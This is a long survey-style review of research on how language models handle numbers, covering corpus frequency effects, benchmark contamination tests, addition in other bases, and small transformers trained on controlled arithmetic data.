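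*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* also compared internal representations with answers. It counted 6 million whole numbers in a sample of web text and found that a number twice as large occurs about 59% as often. Two models represented numbers with roughly logarithmic spacing, so that 10 and 20 were about as far apart as 100 and 200. When comparing expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", Llama 3 8B needed a difference of about 20% to choose reliably, while Mistral 7B showed no comparable threshold. Both models were at chance when comparing durations and distances, even though they represented these with the same logarithmic spacing. So even if corpus frequencies shape how models represent size, a model can represent sizes well and still compare them poorly.

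### Quantities with units

Heuristics can explain some of these failures. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. A model could convert both lengths to metres and compare 1.1 with 1.2. It could also rely on two cues, which number is larger (110) and which unit is larger (the metre). Here the first cue favours 110 cm and the second favours 1.2 m, and the model can't resolve the conflict without knowing how much larger the number and the unit are.

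The models were accurate when the quantities were far apart and much less accurate when they were close. The researchers then tried to predict how strongly Qwen3-4B preferred one answer over the other. For metric lengths that differed by less than a factor of about 1.6, the true difference in length explained only 2% of the variance in the model's preference. The two cues, simplified to which number was larger and which unit was larger, explained 76%. When the researchers changed the parts of the internal vectors that carry these cues, the model's answers shifted accordingly.

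This resembles the rules that Nikankin and colleagues found for arithmetic, and it shows how a model can score well overall without converting units precisely. Sasaki and colleagues didn't count anything in a corpus, so their study can't show whether common quantities are easier to compare.

### Frequency as a rule for choosing

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) links comparison directly to corpus counts, although it covers comparisons of entities such as countries instead of bare numbers. A typical question is whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil has about 15 times the area, but France appears 211.5 million times in the pretraining corpus of the OLMo 2 models and Brazil only 67.3 million times. A model that always named the more frequent country would get this question wrong but would do fairly well overall,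 because larger countries tend to appear more often (the correlation between the logarithms of area and frequency is 0.62).

The researchers trained small models with 163 million weights on about a billion tokens of text, twice over. Most of it came from the OLMo 2 corpus, and they added varying amounts of artificial sentences that state which of two countries is larger. Every 200 training steps, they tested a copy of the model on all pairs of countries in both orders. They then used a logistic regression to predict the model's choices from three things:

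- frequency, as the log ratio of how often the model had seen each country so far;
- position, meaning a general preference for the country named first or last;
- value, as the log ratio of the true areas.

To judge how much the model relied on each factor, the study removed that factor from the regression and measured how much worse the predictions became. The models first chose the more frequent country, then chose by position, and then by area only if they had enough examples.

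| Share of artificial comparisons | Choice by frequency | Choice by position | Choice by area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% or 0.01% | Peaks at step 200, fades by step 1,000 | Lasts to the end | Never appears |
| 0.1% | The same | Appears briefly | From about step 2,500 |
| 1% | The same | Absent | Within the first 1,000 steps |

To check whether the models had memorized the artificial comparisons, the researchers trained another model without any artificial sentences about 4,644 of the 23,220 pairs. The influence of area on its choices rose to a similar level for these pairs, so the model hadn't simply memorized the comparisons.

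They also changed how often countries appeared. In the ordinary mixture, the most common country occurred 6,800 times as often as the rarest. By selecting different documents and evening out the artificial sentences, they reduced this ratio to 11. The early preference for frequent countries almost disappeared, and the models learned to compare areas sooner. This is much better evidence of a causal effect than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed the frequencies themselves. But selecting different documents also changed the topics covered, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge.

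Frequency still had some effect after the models had learned the task. Throughout training on the ordinary mixture, they were more accurate when the right answer was the more frequently mentioned country. This could be a leftover preference for familiar names, or the models may have learned the areas of rarely mentioned countries less well.

Chan and colleagues then studied saved copies of four OLMo 2 models, which had no artificial comparisons in their training. They used nine tasks, such as comparing people's birth years or films' box-office takings, and asked each in both directions (larger and smaller, for example). In the largest model (32 billion weights), frequency was the best predictor of its answers in 15 of the 18 versions after 9 billion tokens of training. Those 15 included eight of the nine versions that asked for the smaller or earlier option, where the more frequent name is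 usually wrong, so the model was probably relying on familiarity at that stage rather than partial knowledge of the answers.

The model with 32 billion weights began to compare countries by area after about 400 billion tokens of training and reached 84.5% accuracy by the end. The 13-billion model began after about a trillion tokens and reached 74.4%. The 1-billion and 7-billion models never did. Accuracy alone would have been a misleading measure of the smallest model's progress, since it scored 66.7% after 5 billion tokens but only 44.3% after 693 billion. An early preference for well-known countries may explain part of the higher score.

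The frequency rule, choosing the more common number, would work badly for bare numbers because smaller numbers are usually more common. A model that followed it would score far below 50% when asked for the larger of two numbers. The near-perfect scores in Yuchi and colleagues' same-notation test show that fully trained models don't follow this rule for ordinary numbers. Models may follow it early in training, which researchers could check by applying Chan and colleagues' regression to number comparisons made by the first saved copies of OLMo 2. Pairs of years would help separate a preference for frequent numbers from a preference for small ones, because the larger year is sometimes the more common one, as with 1850 and 2000.

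## Tests that change the numbers or the format of a problem

Most developers keep their pretraining corpora private, so outsiders can't count how often a number occurs in them. But anyone can take a problem that a model solves, change its numbers or format without changing the method of solving it, and check whether the model still succeeds. If accuracy falls, the model may have relied on something specific to the original problem.

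Sivakumar and Moosavi (2023), in *FERMAT*, used this approach with 1,111 short word problems, in which 94.89% of the numbers were one- or two-digit whole numbers. They generated up to 18 versions of each problem, keeping the wording the same. One problem gives the price of a euro as 5 yen and asks for the price of 25 euros. Some versions change only how the numbers are written, so 25 becomes 25.0 or "twenty-five". Others keep the digits but change the size, so 25 becomes 2.5, and others use new numbers such as 886 and 621. A model with a general procedure should do as well with 25.0 as with 25, while a model that recalls answers might not.

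Without the training corpus, a tester can't check how rare the changed problem is. Accuracy may also fall because the new numbers are harder to calculate with or because the model misinterprets an unusual instruction.

### A familiar formula and a rare one

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) compared two formulas that require the same operations. The first converts Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32. The second multiplies by 7/5 and adds 31, which has no particular use and so rarely appears in text. GPT-4 answered 33% of the questions correctly with the first formula and none with the second.

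The Celsius answers might have been more common numbers, so the researchers chose new inputs that gave both formulas the same answers. GPT-4 then scored 44% with the common formula and 0% with the rare one, and GPT-3.5 scored 60% and 1%.

This control leaves two possible explanations. As McCoy and colleagues point out, text for international readers often gives a temperature in both units, so GPT-4 may have recalled pairs such as 25 °C and 77 °F. Or it may have learned to apply this one formula through practice. Separate scores for common and uncommon temperatures would help distinguish the two, because recall should work much better for 25 °C than for 437 °C.

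For sorting tasks, the researchers did count phrases, using C4, a public collection of web text. "Alphabetical order" appeared 95,942 times and "reverse alphabetical order" 629 times. GPT-4 sorted words correctly 80% of the time in alphabetical order and 32% in reverse. The counts for "ascending order" (21,562) and "descending order" (31,378) were much closer, and GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well both ways, at 82% and 80%. Sorting backwards is therefore not hard in itself. The comparison suggests that the frequency of a task can matter as well as the frequency of its numbers, though C4 is only a stand-in for GPT-4's training data.

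A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of these tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems in steps. It scored about the same on the common and rare versions of five tasks, including the two formulas. Since accuracy near 100% leaves little room for a gap, the researchers also compared how many tokens o1 used in its hidden steps. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% against 100%), but used far more tokens. It used almost the same number of tokens for the two formulas, so the familiar one no longer had any measurable advantage. However, o1 still did better with alphabetical than with reverse order when every word in the list began with the same letter.

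The strongest models have improved since then, so the original questions would probably be too easy to reveal a difference in how well these models handle common and rare formulas.

### Addition in other number bases

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) kept the method of addition but changed the number base. Base 9 uses only the digits 0 to 8, and a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. To add 47 and 36 in base 9, one starts with 7 + 6, which is thirteen, or one nine and four units, so one writes 4 and carries 1. The next column is 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 84, compared with 83 in base 10.

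GPT-4 had the following accuracy (%) on two-digit additions:

| Base | No written steps | Written steps | Written steps, 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 88.4 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 88.7 |

To check that the model understood the instruction, Wu and colleagues asked it which number comes next in each base. GPT-4 was right 90% of the time in base 9 and 91% in base 11, so misunderstanding can explain only some of its failures. It did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rarer. The researchers call this a memorization-like effect.

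They acknowledge that the bases may differ in difficulty. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, for example, but this could hardly reduce accuracy from 100% to 23.4%. A more serious problem is that schoolbook addition relies on memorized facts. Someone adding in base 10 knows that 7 and 6 make 13, but in base 9 they make 14. A model could have a general procedure for columns and carries and still fail because it memorized only the base-10 sums of single digits. The low score shows that GPT-4's method was partly specific to base 10, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 had memorized whole sums.

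Sixteen worked examples raised the model's accuracy in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4% with no further training (last column of the table), which suggests that the first score understates what the model could do. The gains were levelling off by then, so more examples would probably not have closed the remaining gap of 11 points.

Wu and colleagues report further signs of memorization with longer numbers. When GPT-4 wrote out its steps and was given no examples, going from two digits to four lowered its accuracy from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. They argue that added complexity would affect memorized sums less. But there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, far too many for GPT-4 to have seen most of the sums. Accumulating errors explain the difference more simply. If each column fails independently at a fixed rate, four-digit accuracy should be the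 square of two-digit accuracy. That gives 14.9% in base 9, close to the measured 14.6%, and 96.4% in base 10, well above the measured 83.4%. Accuracy in base 10 therefore fell more than expected, whereas memorization should have made it fall less.

### New versions of school word problems

Many developers test their models on GSM8K, the collection of school word problems for which corpus counts were of little use. Its questions have been public since 2021, so models may have seen them in training. Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned 1,205 new problems in the same style for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They called the new set GSM1k and kept it private.

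Human annotators wrote the GSM1k problems without help from any language model, and the researchers matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to GSM8K. When 19 other annotators tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 problems from GSM1k and 4.07 from GSM8K. Harder problems are therefore unlikely to explain a lower score on GSM1k.

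Accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems. Phi and Mistral models did worse on them at almost every size, while the leading Gemini, GPT and Claude models showed little or no drop. Models with larger drops tended to assign a higher probability to the text of GSM8K problems, which suggests that they had partly memorized the test. Phi-2's accuracy was 6% lower, but it still solved more than half of the new problems. Memorization had raised its score, but it could also solve problems it had never seen. Bolton and colleagues note that by 2026 AI systems had resolved long-open mathematical problems, including some of Paul Erdős's conjectures and the Navier–Stokes problem. Models can therefore go beyond their training data, and the remaining question is what we can conclude from a given score.

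Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They tested 25 models on the resulting 50 sets of 100 problems. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores differed by more than 12 points, and Phi-3.5-mini's by about 15. Most models also did better on the original problems than on the average new set. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing only the names, but GPT-4o's total drop was negligible. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models aren't capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead try to reproduce steps from their training data.

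The differences between the 50 sets are weak evidence for this, because chance alone could produce them. If a model had an 80% chance of solving each problem, its scores on sets of 100 would have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets would typically be about 18 points apart. The spread would be smaller if some problems were much easier than others. A model that used a general procedure but made occasional errors would also show this kind of variation, so the average drop from the original problems is more informative.

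*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* tested that drop again in 20 of the open models, using a regression that let difficulty vary by template. The drop was statistically significant in only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had chosen ranges meant to stay close to the original numbers. After controlling for number size, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. This weakens the original conclusion, but it doesn't show that the models without a significant drop were unaffected, because a comparison based on 100 original problems can easily miss a small drop. If changing the problems had no effect on any model, we would expect only about one of the 20 tests to be significant, but eight were before controlling for number size.

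In the re-evaluation, the eight models also wrote short Python programs to do the calculations. Number size then no longer had a significant effect on accuracy. Phi-2's drop in accuracy from original to new problems also disappeared, which suggests that it could set up the problems but miscalculated with the larger numbers. In Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the drop appeared only with the original prompt. The paper attributes this to patterns learned from training data, but acknowledges that sensitivity to the prompt's format could also explain it.

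All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion weights, and none is newer than the 2024 study. The best models scored above 95% on GSM8K by June 2024, so the same test could detect only small drops in current ones.

### Multiplying 47 by 86 in one go

In 2026, Bolton and colleagues gave five small models bare prompts such as "47 × 86 =" to see how they fail without written steps. They tested all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, along with shorter and longer problems. Overall accuracy ranged from 25.0% for Llama 3.2 3B to 60.8% for Qwen3.5-0.8B, which did better than the larger Qwen3.5-2B (56.4%). Qwen3.5-2B solved about two thirds of the problems with one- or two-digit operands, but only 26.5% of those with two three-digit operands. Accuracy generally fell as long multiplication required more carries.

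Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average, which is about 44 for 47 × 86 = 4042. Its wrong digits also tended to have the same parity (odd or even) as the correct ones. This tendency was strongest in the tens digit, where 92.7% of wrong digits matched, compared with about 44% by chance. The model would therefore be much more likely to answer 4062 than 4052.

Heuristics could produce such errors if one rule narrowed down the size of the answer and another determined whether a digit was odd or even, but no rule determined the digit itself. A small error alone wouldn't rule out recall, because a model that retrieved the answer to 47 × 85 would give 3995, which is also about 1.2% off. But recalling the products of neighbouring numbers would not usually preserve whether the tens digit is odd or even. The pattern was much weaker in the other two Qwen models and absent in the Llama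 and Gemma models, so it may be peculiar to Qwen.

Bolton and colleagues didn't compare their results with corpus counts. If someone ran the same test on a model with a public corpus, the complete set of two-digit products would be well suited to a regression on frequency, size and divisibility.

### Multiplying 47 by 86 in written steps

A model that can write out its work doesn't need to find the whole product at once. It can split the problem into parts:

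47 × 86 = (40 × 80) + (7 × 80) + (40 × 6) + (7 × 6)

= 3200 + 560 + 240 + 42 = 4042

Apart from the zeros, the four products are 4 × 8, 7 × 8, 4 × 6 and 7 × 6, which appear in every multiplication table. The frequency of 47 and 86 in the corpus then matters much less, because every pair of two-digit numbers breaks down into products of single digits. Frequency could still affect the individual steps, and counting only the operands would miss this. If a model is less reliable on 7 × 8 than on 4 × 6, it will make more mistakes on every problem that includes 7 × 8, however common the original operands are.

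Longer numbers would still be harder because they take more steps, and each step can introduce an error. If each step is correct 99% of the time, the four products and three additions above give the right answer about 93% of the time. Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16 products and 15 additions, so the answer would be right only about 73% of the time.

Some evidence suggests that the frequency of calculation steps matters. According to Mirzadeh and colleagues, Dziri and colleagues (2023) found that the complete sequences of calculations behind correct answers appeared in training data much more often than those behind wrong answers. This is again a correlation, and length might explain it, since longer sequences are both rarer and more error-prone.

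Asking a model to show its steps doesn't always help. When the prompt had no worked examples, asking for steps lowered GPT-4's accuracy in base 8 from 82.3% to 60.2%. It also lowered the accuracy of PaLM 2, a Google model, on ordinary two-digit addition from 98.7% to 82.2%. Adding a single worked example raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 8 to 97.3%. The benefit seems to depend on whether the model writes down a sound method.

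A model that writes correct steps still has to turn them into a final answer. Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, tested how three models with 1 to 3 billion weights do this on 500 GSM8K problems. The final answer matched the last number in the written steps at least 96% of the time, and at least 90% of the time when the answer was wrong. This is expected, since written work normally ends with its result. Liu therefore took solutions that the models had got right and replaced the result with a wrong number, leaving the earlier steps intact. The models then gave the right answer at most 8.4% of the time.

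When Liu instead cut the solution off before the result, accuracy was 39.9% for the Qwen model, 18.3% for Llama and 5.8% for Gemma. The models could therefore sometimes complete the calculation, but they tended to copy a number if one was available. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, copied wrong numbers less often. When Liu added a wrong number after the correct result, the small Qwen and Llama models copied it 87–95% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the larger Qwen and 5–32% for the larger Llama.

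The small models may still have calculated the last number while writing the steps, a stage Liu makes no claim about. But if a model simply copies its final answer, any effect of number frequency must come mainly from the earlier steps. A score based only on final answers can't show where in the process that effect occurs.

### Later training and unusual formats

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) tested Olmo 3 7B after each of the three training stages that followed pretraining. The stages used sample answers, then preferences between pairs of answers, and finally reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Accuracy across the three versions was 97.7–99.6% on two-digit addition, roughly 75–82% with four digits, and 60.4–72.8% with six.

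Dalton searched this later training data, which is public, for 98 different test sums at each length. The data contained 76 of the two-digit sums, one of the four-digit sums (9999 + 1) and none of the six-digit sums, so the model could have recalled many of the two-digit answers. The search didn't cover the pretraining corpus, but there are 810 billion ordered pairs of six-digit numbers, and writing out all their sums would take trillions of tokens, so Olmo must have calculated most of its correct six-digit answers in some way.

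If each column failed independently at the same rate, six-digit accuracy would be the cube of two-digit accuracy, or at least 93%. The measured accuracy is much lower. Recall of two-digit sums could explain this, but so could problems specific to longer numbers, such as misaligned digits.

Written steps raised the final version's accuracy from 86.9% to 93.1%, while neither earlier version's accuracy changed significantly. These figures include only problems on which the model finished its answer both with and without steps. The final version finished both answers on 291 of 384 problems and often failed to finish six-digit ones, so the gain applies mostly to easier sums. The gain was also not significantly larger than the one after the first stage. But when Dalton gave each version steps written by the others, all three did best with those from the final version. Later training seems to have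 made the written steps more useful without greatly changing how well the model could use them.

As with GPT-3.5's long additions, the number of carries didn't predict which sums were hard. All three versions scored at least 96.8% on sums where a carry ran through every column, but only 65.6–73.8% on sums whose digits suggested carrying but didn't produce a long chain of carries. This is further evidence against the idea that the models follow the schoolbook procedure and make errors in some steps. However, some sums with long chains of carries, such as 9999 + 1, may be easy because they are familiar or have very regular answers.

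Dalton also changed the format. With a vertical bar between the digits of each operand, the final version's accuracy fell from 85.9% to 56.3%. When the model had to write the answer in reverse order, starting with the units, the final version's accuracy fell to 56.9% and the first version's fell from 81.6% to 22.7%. Column addition finds the units digit first, so reverse order should suit a model that adds that way. The drop suggests that Olmo's method depends on writing numbers in the usual order. But each format used different sums, and the model also had to follow an unfamiliar instruction, so the size of the drop doesn't measure how badly it adds.

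## Training models on chosen distributions of numbers

In GPT-J's training text, a number's frequency is correlated with its size and roundness, which makes their effects hard to separate. Researchers can avoid this by training a model on arithmetic problems they generate themselves. They choose which numbers appear, how often, and which problems to hold out, so they can attribute differences in accuracy to the data. The drawback is that most of these models are hundreds of times smaller than GPT-J, and many were trained only on arithmetic.

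### How many sums a model needs to see

In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 59, where sums restart from 0 at 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Each number was a single token, which gave 3,481 ordered pairs. Some problems stated the operands directly and others used variables, as in "c = 1, c + 3". About 30% of the pairs never appeared in training in any form, and the model got 99.4% of these right.

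They seem to have withheld 1 + 3 without also withholding 3 + 1, which makes the test easier. But a model that had only memorized its training pairs and learned that order doesn't matter would get about 70% of the withheld pairs right, so the network must have learned more.

Exoo and colleagues then trained other models on different shares of the pairs. The models could answer unseen pairs only if the training data contained at least a quarter of all pairs, or about 870. The frequency of a type of problem also mattered. Models reliably added two variables only if they had seen at least one such problem for every five with plain numbers.

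*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee et al., 2023) suggests why there is a threshold. A network with 10.6 million weights, using one token per character, learned two-digit addition almost perfectly from about 1,500 of the 10,000 possible pairs. The paper compares this to filling in the gaps in an addition table. If the table shows that 23 + 18 = 41, 23 + 50 = 73 and 40 + 50 = 90, then 40 + 18 must be 41 + 90 − 73 = 58, because any two rows differ by a constant. An algorithm that fills gaps this way also starts to succeed at about 1,500 entries. With fewer, too many gaps can't be worked out from the known sums.

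The share of pairs a model needs varies a lot between tasks. On three-digit addition, with answers written units digit first, the same network went from failure to near-perfect accuracy between 1,000 and 4,000 examples, at most 0.4% of the million possible pairs. This is probably because the numbers share digits, so every sum with a 7 and a 6 in the same column gives practice for all the others, whereas the 59 tokens in the clock task have no parts in common.

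The thresholds are much closer together when counted in examples, ranging from about 900 to a few thousand. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) fits this pattern. There, a model working in base 8 reached 36% accuracy after training on 1,000 different integers up to 10,000, and 93% after training on 2,000. However, the tasks and models differ, and the 36% and 93% figures each come from a single run.

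A model trained on nearly all of a very small set of problems may still fail on the rest. In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) trained models on all 200 additions and subtractions of single digits except 5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5. Their smallest model, with about 1,460 weights, solved all four in ten attempts each. Three larger models, with between 5,260 and 10.6 million weights, scored zero on them, although the smallest of the three briefly got a couple of the additions right early in training. Barron and White conclude that small models have to find the rule because they can't store the examples, while larger models memorize.

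Model size can't be the whole explanation, because Barron and White's largest model has essentially the same architecture as the network Lee and colleagues trained, which did well on unseen sums after training on thousands of examples. It seems more likely that 196 examples are too few to make a model with spare capacity do more than memorize them. Barron and White also report each model's best score from about 120 checks during training. This makes the smallest model look more reliable than it was, although the larger models had the same advantage.

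They then tested the smallest model on operands up to 19, leaving out the single-digit problems. It got none of the additions right and 4.75% of the subtractions. The researchers take this as evidence that it had not learned a general arithmetic procedure. The test is harsh because the model had seen two-digit numbers only in answers, never as operands. Still, it shows that solving unseen problems within a range is weak evidence that a model can solve problems outside it.

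### Numbers that never appear in training

Lee and colleagues tested whether a model can add only numbers that it has often seen as operands by removing 500 of the numbers below 1,000 from the training data. When the model wrote its answers starting with the units digit, it still scored 100% on sums with the missing numbers. They contrast this result with the correlation that Razeghi and colleagues found between accuracy and the frequency of numbers in training data.

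Tokenization may explain much of the difference. The small network receives 537 as 5, 3 and 7, which all occur in many other sums. GPT-J has single tokens for many common numbers, so its input doesn't show that 23 and 24 share a digit.

Lee and colleagues also removed a digit from one position in the training data. A model trained without a 5 in the units column had 66% accuracy on sums with a 5 there, compared with 99.9% for the model trained on everything. Removing 5 in the same way lowered accuracy from 99.95% to 94.2% for the tens column and from 100% to 85.45% for the hundreds column. When the models wrote their answers in the usual order, accuracy fell by 8 to 11 percentage points for all three columns. Accuracy therefore depended on which digits appeared in which positions during training, which a count of whole numbers would not capture.

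### How uneven frequency can help

In *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, Charton (2023) trained four-layer models to find the largest number that divides two others, such as 40 for 160 and 120. The models trained on pairs of numbers up to a million, and Charton changed how often small numbers appeared in those pairs.

When all operands were equally likely, the base-10 model got 84.7% of random pairs right, but it recognized only 13 of the greatest common divisors (GCDs) from 1 to 100. All 13 were products of 2s and 5s, which one can detect from a number's last digits. For pairs whose GCD was 7 the model answered 1, and for 15 it answered 5. It still scored well because 61% of random pairs have a GCD of 1.

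Charton then drew the training operands log-uniformly, which gives as many one-digit numbers as six-digit ones. Both operands were below 100 in 11% of the examples. The test sets stayed the same, with mostly large operands.

| Operands in training | GCDs in training | GCDs learned, out of 100 | Accuracy on random pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Natural frequencies | 13 | 84.7 |
| Log-uniform | Natural frequencies | 48 | 97.6 |
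| Log-uniform | Log-uniform | 65 | 94.3 |
| Uniform | Uniform | 10 to 17 | Unstable |

Charton suggests that the model memorizes easy cases, which then help it learn harder ones, much as children learn multiplication tables before long multiplication. The experiment shows that changing the data caused the improvement, but it doesn't test this explanation. Either way, making small numbers more common improved the model's answers for large numbers, even though each large number became rarer. The frequency of one number can therefore affect accuracy on another, and comparing each number's count with the model's accuracy on that number can't detect this effect.

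The last row of the table shows that an even distribution of GCDs can hurt accuracy. Before a model can distinguish GCDs of 1, 3, 7 and 9, its best answer for all of them is the most common one, 1. When every GCD was equally common in training, no single answer was best, and the model's answer for the whole group kept changing. Accuracy on random pairs went from 81% to 6% to 4% in three successive checks.

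Extra small numbers in the training data also help models learn addition. Lee and colleagues built a training set of 10,000 sums with all 100 single-digit sums, 900 two-digit sums and 9,000 three-digit sums, and gave equal weight to sums with zero, one, two and three carries. If they had sampled operands below 1,000 uniformly, only one sum in 10,000 would have had two single-digit operands. Their training set improved accuracy across the board compared with uniform sampling, under which the model did poorly even on two-digit addition. Although the researchers call their data balanced, any particular single-digit sum is about a hundred times as likely to appear in it as any particular three-digit sum.

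Ordinary text is also skewed toward small numbers. In log-uniform data, a number twice as large occurs half as often, a rate of decline between those given earlier for web text and books. So although this skew gives a model fewer examples of large numbers, it might also help the model learn a rule that works for them.

In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason why the choice of examples matters so much. They trained a network with 10.6 million weights to add four numbers below 1,000. It learned the leading digit of the answer first and the units digit last, even when it had to write the units digit first. Writing the units first slowed learning here, although it had helped Lee and colleagues with sums of two numbers.

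Zhao and colleagues argue that models learn the easiest correlations first. In uniform data, an operand's leading digit gives some information about the sum's leading digit, but its units digit alone gives none about the sum's units digit. Small sums have fewer digits, which may make the remaining relationships easier to find, though the study doesn't test this. Uniform sampling can also make useful cases rare. When two four-digit numbers are drawn at random, only about one pair in 900 has the same first three digits, so a model learning to compare numbers rarely needs the last digit.

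### A rule and its exceptions in one model

A recalled answer and a calculated one look the same if both are correct. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, avoided this problem by having a model memorize wrong answers. They trained a four-layer model on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers, 5% of which had wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143 (the correct answer is 5485). Every digit of these answers was wrong, so none of them could come from correct addition. The held-out set was another 10,000 sums, all with correct answers. The accuracies below are for the first digit of the answer.

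By step 4,000, the model gave the correct first digit for nearly all the sums that had wrong answers in the training data, although it had never seen their correct answers. After about step 5,000, it began to switch to the wrong answers. By the end of training, it reproduced both the correct and the wrong training answers almost perfectly, and it was also almost perfect on the held-out sums.

Memorizing the exceptions didn't erase the model's ability to add those numbers. When Du and colleagues supplied the correct first digit for an exception, the model nearly always completed the correct sum. They also read off the model's top answer at an intermediate layer, which was the correct digit in about half the cases and the memorized one in about 10%. The final layer almost always gave the memorized digit.

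They found a similar dependence in questions about people, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" Erasing the mentor's identity from the model's internal vectors made it less likely to give a memorized wrong answer, even though it could in principle have recalled that answer without identifying the mentor. Recall therefore used some of the same intermediate results as reasoning.

The addition model both memorizes and calculates, and which one determines the answer depends on the problem. In a model trained on the web, most memorized sums are presumably correct, so a test score wouldn't reveal which one the model had used. If such a model also had an unreliable procedure for addition, recall would make it more accurate on common problems than on rare ones. That gap would be partly due to memorization, but it would be wrong to infer from it that the model couldn't add.

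Du and colleagues point out that some models memorize their training data and only much later learn a rule that works on new examples, which researchers call grokking. The distribution of the data can also influence whether a model learns both to memorize and to generalize. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) studied a task unrelated to arithmetic, in which a model could either recall an item's label from training or infer it from examples in the prompt. When all items were equally common, the model learned only to use the examples. When item frequencies were skewed like those of words in natural language, it learned to do both, though it never memorized the rare items.

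### Learning from text without sums

If models can only repeat sums from their corpus, training on text without arithmetic should not help them do arithmetic. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) first trained tiny two-layer models on sequences that simple programs can generate, such as correctly nested brackets. They then trained the models to add five-digit numbers.

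Without pretraining on brackets, models got an average of 59.1% of the digits in addition answers right. Pretraining on 16 types of bracket raised this to 87.8%, but pretraining on only four types lowered it to 52.7%. If errors were independent, a score of 87.8% would mean that fewer than half of all six-digit answers were entirely correct. Pretraining improved multiplication only slightly, from 42.7% to 46.7% at best, and the scores varied by about 5 points between runs. Every model later trained on the arithmetic itself, so the brackets evidently made addition easier to learn in some cases but didn't teach it.

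Pretraining on ordinary text can have a similar benefit. In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) found that pretrained versions of T5, a Google language model, needed about a tenth as many examples to learn 60-digit addition as versions trained from scratch. To check whether the pretrained models had already seen the sums, the researchers took a pretrained version with 220 million weights and trained it on 1,000 additions in each of several number bases, labelling each digit with its place value. On numbers equivalent to 15 decimal digits, it scored 99.3% in base 10 and 97.6% in base 19, while models without pretraining scored zero in every base. Hardly anyone writes sums in base 19, so memorized sums can't explain much of the advantage.

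*Nothing from Something* tested a harder kind of transfer, to problems involving 0 when the arithmetic data never used 0 as a number on its own. Before training a model with 124 million weights on web text, the researchers turned numerals into words and dropped texts with mathematical symbols. They then trained it on 10,000 problems such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13, in which 0 appeared only as the last digit of answers like 10. The paper reports that the model never learned to solve problems such as 3 − 3 or 2 + 6 + 0, and neither did versions without language pretraining, including one with only 800,000 weights.

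The researchers then included between 1 and 1,024 problems with zero among the 10,000 training problems. With language pretraining, 64 such problems were enough for more than 60% accuracy on new problems with zero, and 1,024 were enough for more than 90%. Without language pretraining, the model needed about twice as many to reach the same accuracy. Training went through the whole set about 160 times, so even these few examples were repeated often.

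This is good evidence that a number's frequency can affect accuracy, because zero stays the same size however often it appears. But when the researchers held out the other digits in turn, the model did best on those in the middle of the range and worst on 0 and 9. They suggest that the model can infer how to treat a missing 5 from its neighbours on both sides, which would make frequency matter less for some numbers than for others.

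### From small models to web-trained ones

Larger models, like small ones, often fail on numbers longer than those in their arithmetic training. Nogueira and colleagues found that T5 models trained on sums of up to 15 digits scored zero on 20-digit sums, even with 3 billion weights. However, the largest model reached 98.8% on 60-digit addition after training on up to 50 digits. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that accuracy dropped sharply beyond the trained lengths in pretrained models with up to 7 billion weights, after further training on 50,000 sums. Models can thus learn a method that works on operands they have never seen but still depends on the length of the numbers.

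The coverage thresholds are probably much less informative about web-trained models. GPT-J's corpus very likely contained more than a quarter of all products of two-digit numbers, yet GPT-J solved only 25.5% of two-digit multiplication problems when given two examples in the prompt. Multiplication is harder than addition on a clock, and the arithmetic in GPT-J's corpus appeared in many formats, scattered among other text. Even a little unrelated text can hurt a very small model's arithmetic. When Barron and White added 50 sentences about capital cities to the training data, their smallest model no longer solved the held-out problems, and its overall addition accuracy fell to 31.2%.

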